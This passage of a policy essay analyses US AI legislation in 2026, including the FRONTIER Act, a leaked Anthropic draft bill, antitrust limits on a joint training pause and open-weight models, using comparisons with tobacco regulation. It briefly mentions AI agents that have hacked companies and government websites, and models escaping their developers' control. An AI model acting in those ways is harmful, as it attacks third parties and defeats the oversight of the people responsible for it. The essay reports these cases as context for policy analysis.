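### What Congress might pass

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Their June draft required developers to undergo audits and disclose more about their models. It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal proposal so far but thought the block on state laws made it worse than nothing.

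Congress made a similar trade when it required cigarette warnings in 1965. The three-year limit would make this version less damaging, although three years is a long time in AI.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

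Many safety advocates disliked the draft. The table follows the comparison in Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards and get a license | Certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Easier | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court, which gives its view no special weight |
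| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and state legislatures and courts can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The bottom right-hand entry could have prevented the nonprofits' lawsuit. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

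Three senators were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays a report by Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly, which some developers might find uncomfortable, but it opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against models.

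None of these proposals seems to set a limit on training. They deal mostly with audits, disclosure and the blocking of particular models.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and many of them want to regulate AI. Bills that haven't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. President Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves, most visibly in the White House accord, though he has said he is open to more rules. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a strict limit on scaling looks unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his mind.

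Congressional committees can investigate without the president's approval. They can demand internal documents and call executives to testify under oath. Such documents and testimony did great harm to the cigarette companies.

### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

| | Cigarette companies in the 1990s | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Millions of smokers already sick or dead | Some users, while the catastrophes are still forecasts |
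| What executives said | Denied the danger in public | Warn of the danger in public |
| Federal government | Sued the industry in 1999 | Wants it to stay ahead of China |
| Competitors outside the rules | Sold cigarettes in American shops | Can publish models abroad for anyone to download |

The states could show a court what they had spent on smokers' medical care, but no one can show costs from an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. That could change quickly after a major accident. The nonprofits already point to AI agents that have hacked companies and government websites.

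Tobacco executives' private admissions were damaging because they contradicted the executives' public statements. AI executives have been quite open about the risk of catastrophe, so a plaintiff will struggle to show that they hid it. But their warnings make it easier to prove that they knew about it, which matters if a court has to decide whether a company was reckless.

The warnings might also help the companies, as the warning on cigarette packs helped tobacco companies. A company could argue that customers knew the risks and used its models anyway. But that argument wouldn't work against someone who never used AI and lost their savings to an AI-assisted cyberattack. The states avoided the same argument when they sued tobacco companies in the 1990s.

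Internal documents could still matter in the lawsuits over harm to users. If OpenAI's staff had warned that ChatGPT was harming teenagers while the company called it safe, the documents would look a lot like the tobacco papers. No court has yet found that this happened.

The federal government's position is less consistent than it appears in the table. It wants American companies to lead, but it shut down the best American models for almost three weeks. Security officials can win the argument for a shutdown when a model looks useful to a foreign enemy. They will probably find it much harder to support a general halt, which they may see as helping China catch up.

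### Developers outside the rules

After the 1998 settlement, the states charged new cigarette companies about as much per pack as the companies that had signed it were paying. They could do this because cigarettes have to be brought into a state to be sold there. But Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba can publish a model's weights online, and American businesses can run it on their own computers without paying the developer.

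The US system for reviewing models before release excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). New rules for them might not survive in court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Courts also haven't settled whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) discusses the problem this creates for any licensing system.

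Congress could come closer to the tobacco rule by charging a fee to American cloud companies that run foreign models for their customers. This would protect American developers' sales at home but do less for safety. A dangerous model could harm people in the United States wherever it was built, whereas cigarettes smoked abroad don't give them cancer.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one, because developers need them for training and few companies make them. Restricting chips can slow foreign developers, but it can't make them accept the same limits as American developers.

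### Would a joint pause be legal?

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train more capable models for a year, they might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some of these, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. An agreed pause would be slightly different because the companies could still sell their existing models to as many people as they liked, so a court might look at the pause's effects before deciding.

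Good intentions would not be a sufficient defense. A society of professional engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, saying that a defendant can't justify such an agreement by claiming competition itself is harmful. AI companies defending a pause would have to make a very similar argument.

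Agreements to hold back a technology have led to legal trouble before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced exhaust pollution, and the carmakers settled. An agreement among AI companies to pause would be meant to protect the public, but customers could still claim that it had denied them better products and sue for three times their losses, even if the Justice Department had promised not to prosecute.

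The companies face less antitrust risk if they jointly ask Congress for a law, because the Constitution protects joint lobbying. They can usually agree on common safety tests too. A public promise to pause if every competitor does, which protesters demanded in March 2026, carries a risk somewhere in between. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies for inviting competitors to collude, even when nobody accepted. The risk from an open promise about safety is probably small, but a cautious lawyer would mention it.

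Antitrust law thus pushes the companies back towards stopping alone, the choice they find most expensive. Congress could solve this by exempting a safety pause or by ordering one. The cigarette companies asked for an exemption in 1969 so that they could give up broadcast advertising together, and an AI company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would lose almost nothing by asking for one too. An exemption would allow companies to agree on a pause but wouldn't require them to, and it wouldn't bind developers in China.

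### The rules that developers ask for

AI developers often say they want regulation, which cigarette companies rarely did. In 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, which, according to KQED, requires the biggest developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 15 days. But Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law required little new from it and applied the same duties to its competitors.

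A better test is whether a company supports rules that could stop it from selling or training a model. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Its draft bill four months later included such a process. But the bill would require a court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to a critic whom Hashim cites, it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

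Anthropic has a reasonable defense for wanting a judge involved. The administration had shut down its best models over evidence the company considered trivial, and the two were already in court over the Defense Department's separate attempt to label the company a security risk. But fear of an unfair government doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves or taking away state courts' power to suspend a model.

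Philip Morris also supported regulation when it backed the 2009 law on cigarettes, which forbade the regulator from banning them. Anthropic has so far acted similarly, supporting duties it could meet and resisting broader powers to stop its models.

Anthropic's chief executive has called for more than that, including a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, as saying these ideas were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy. A bill from Anthropic that let the government limit training, including the company's own, would be far stronger evidence than another essay.
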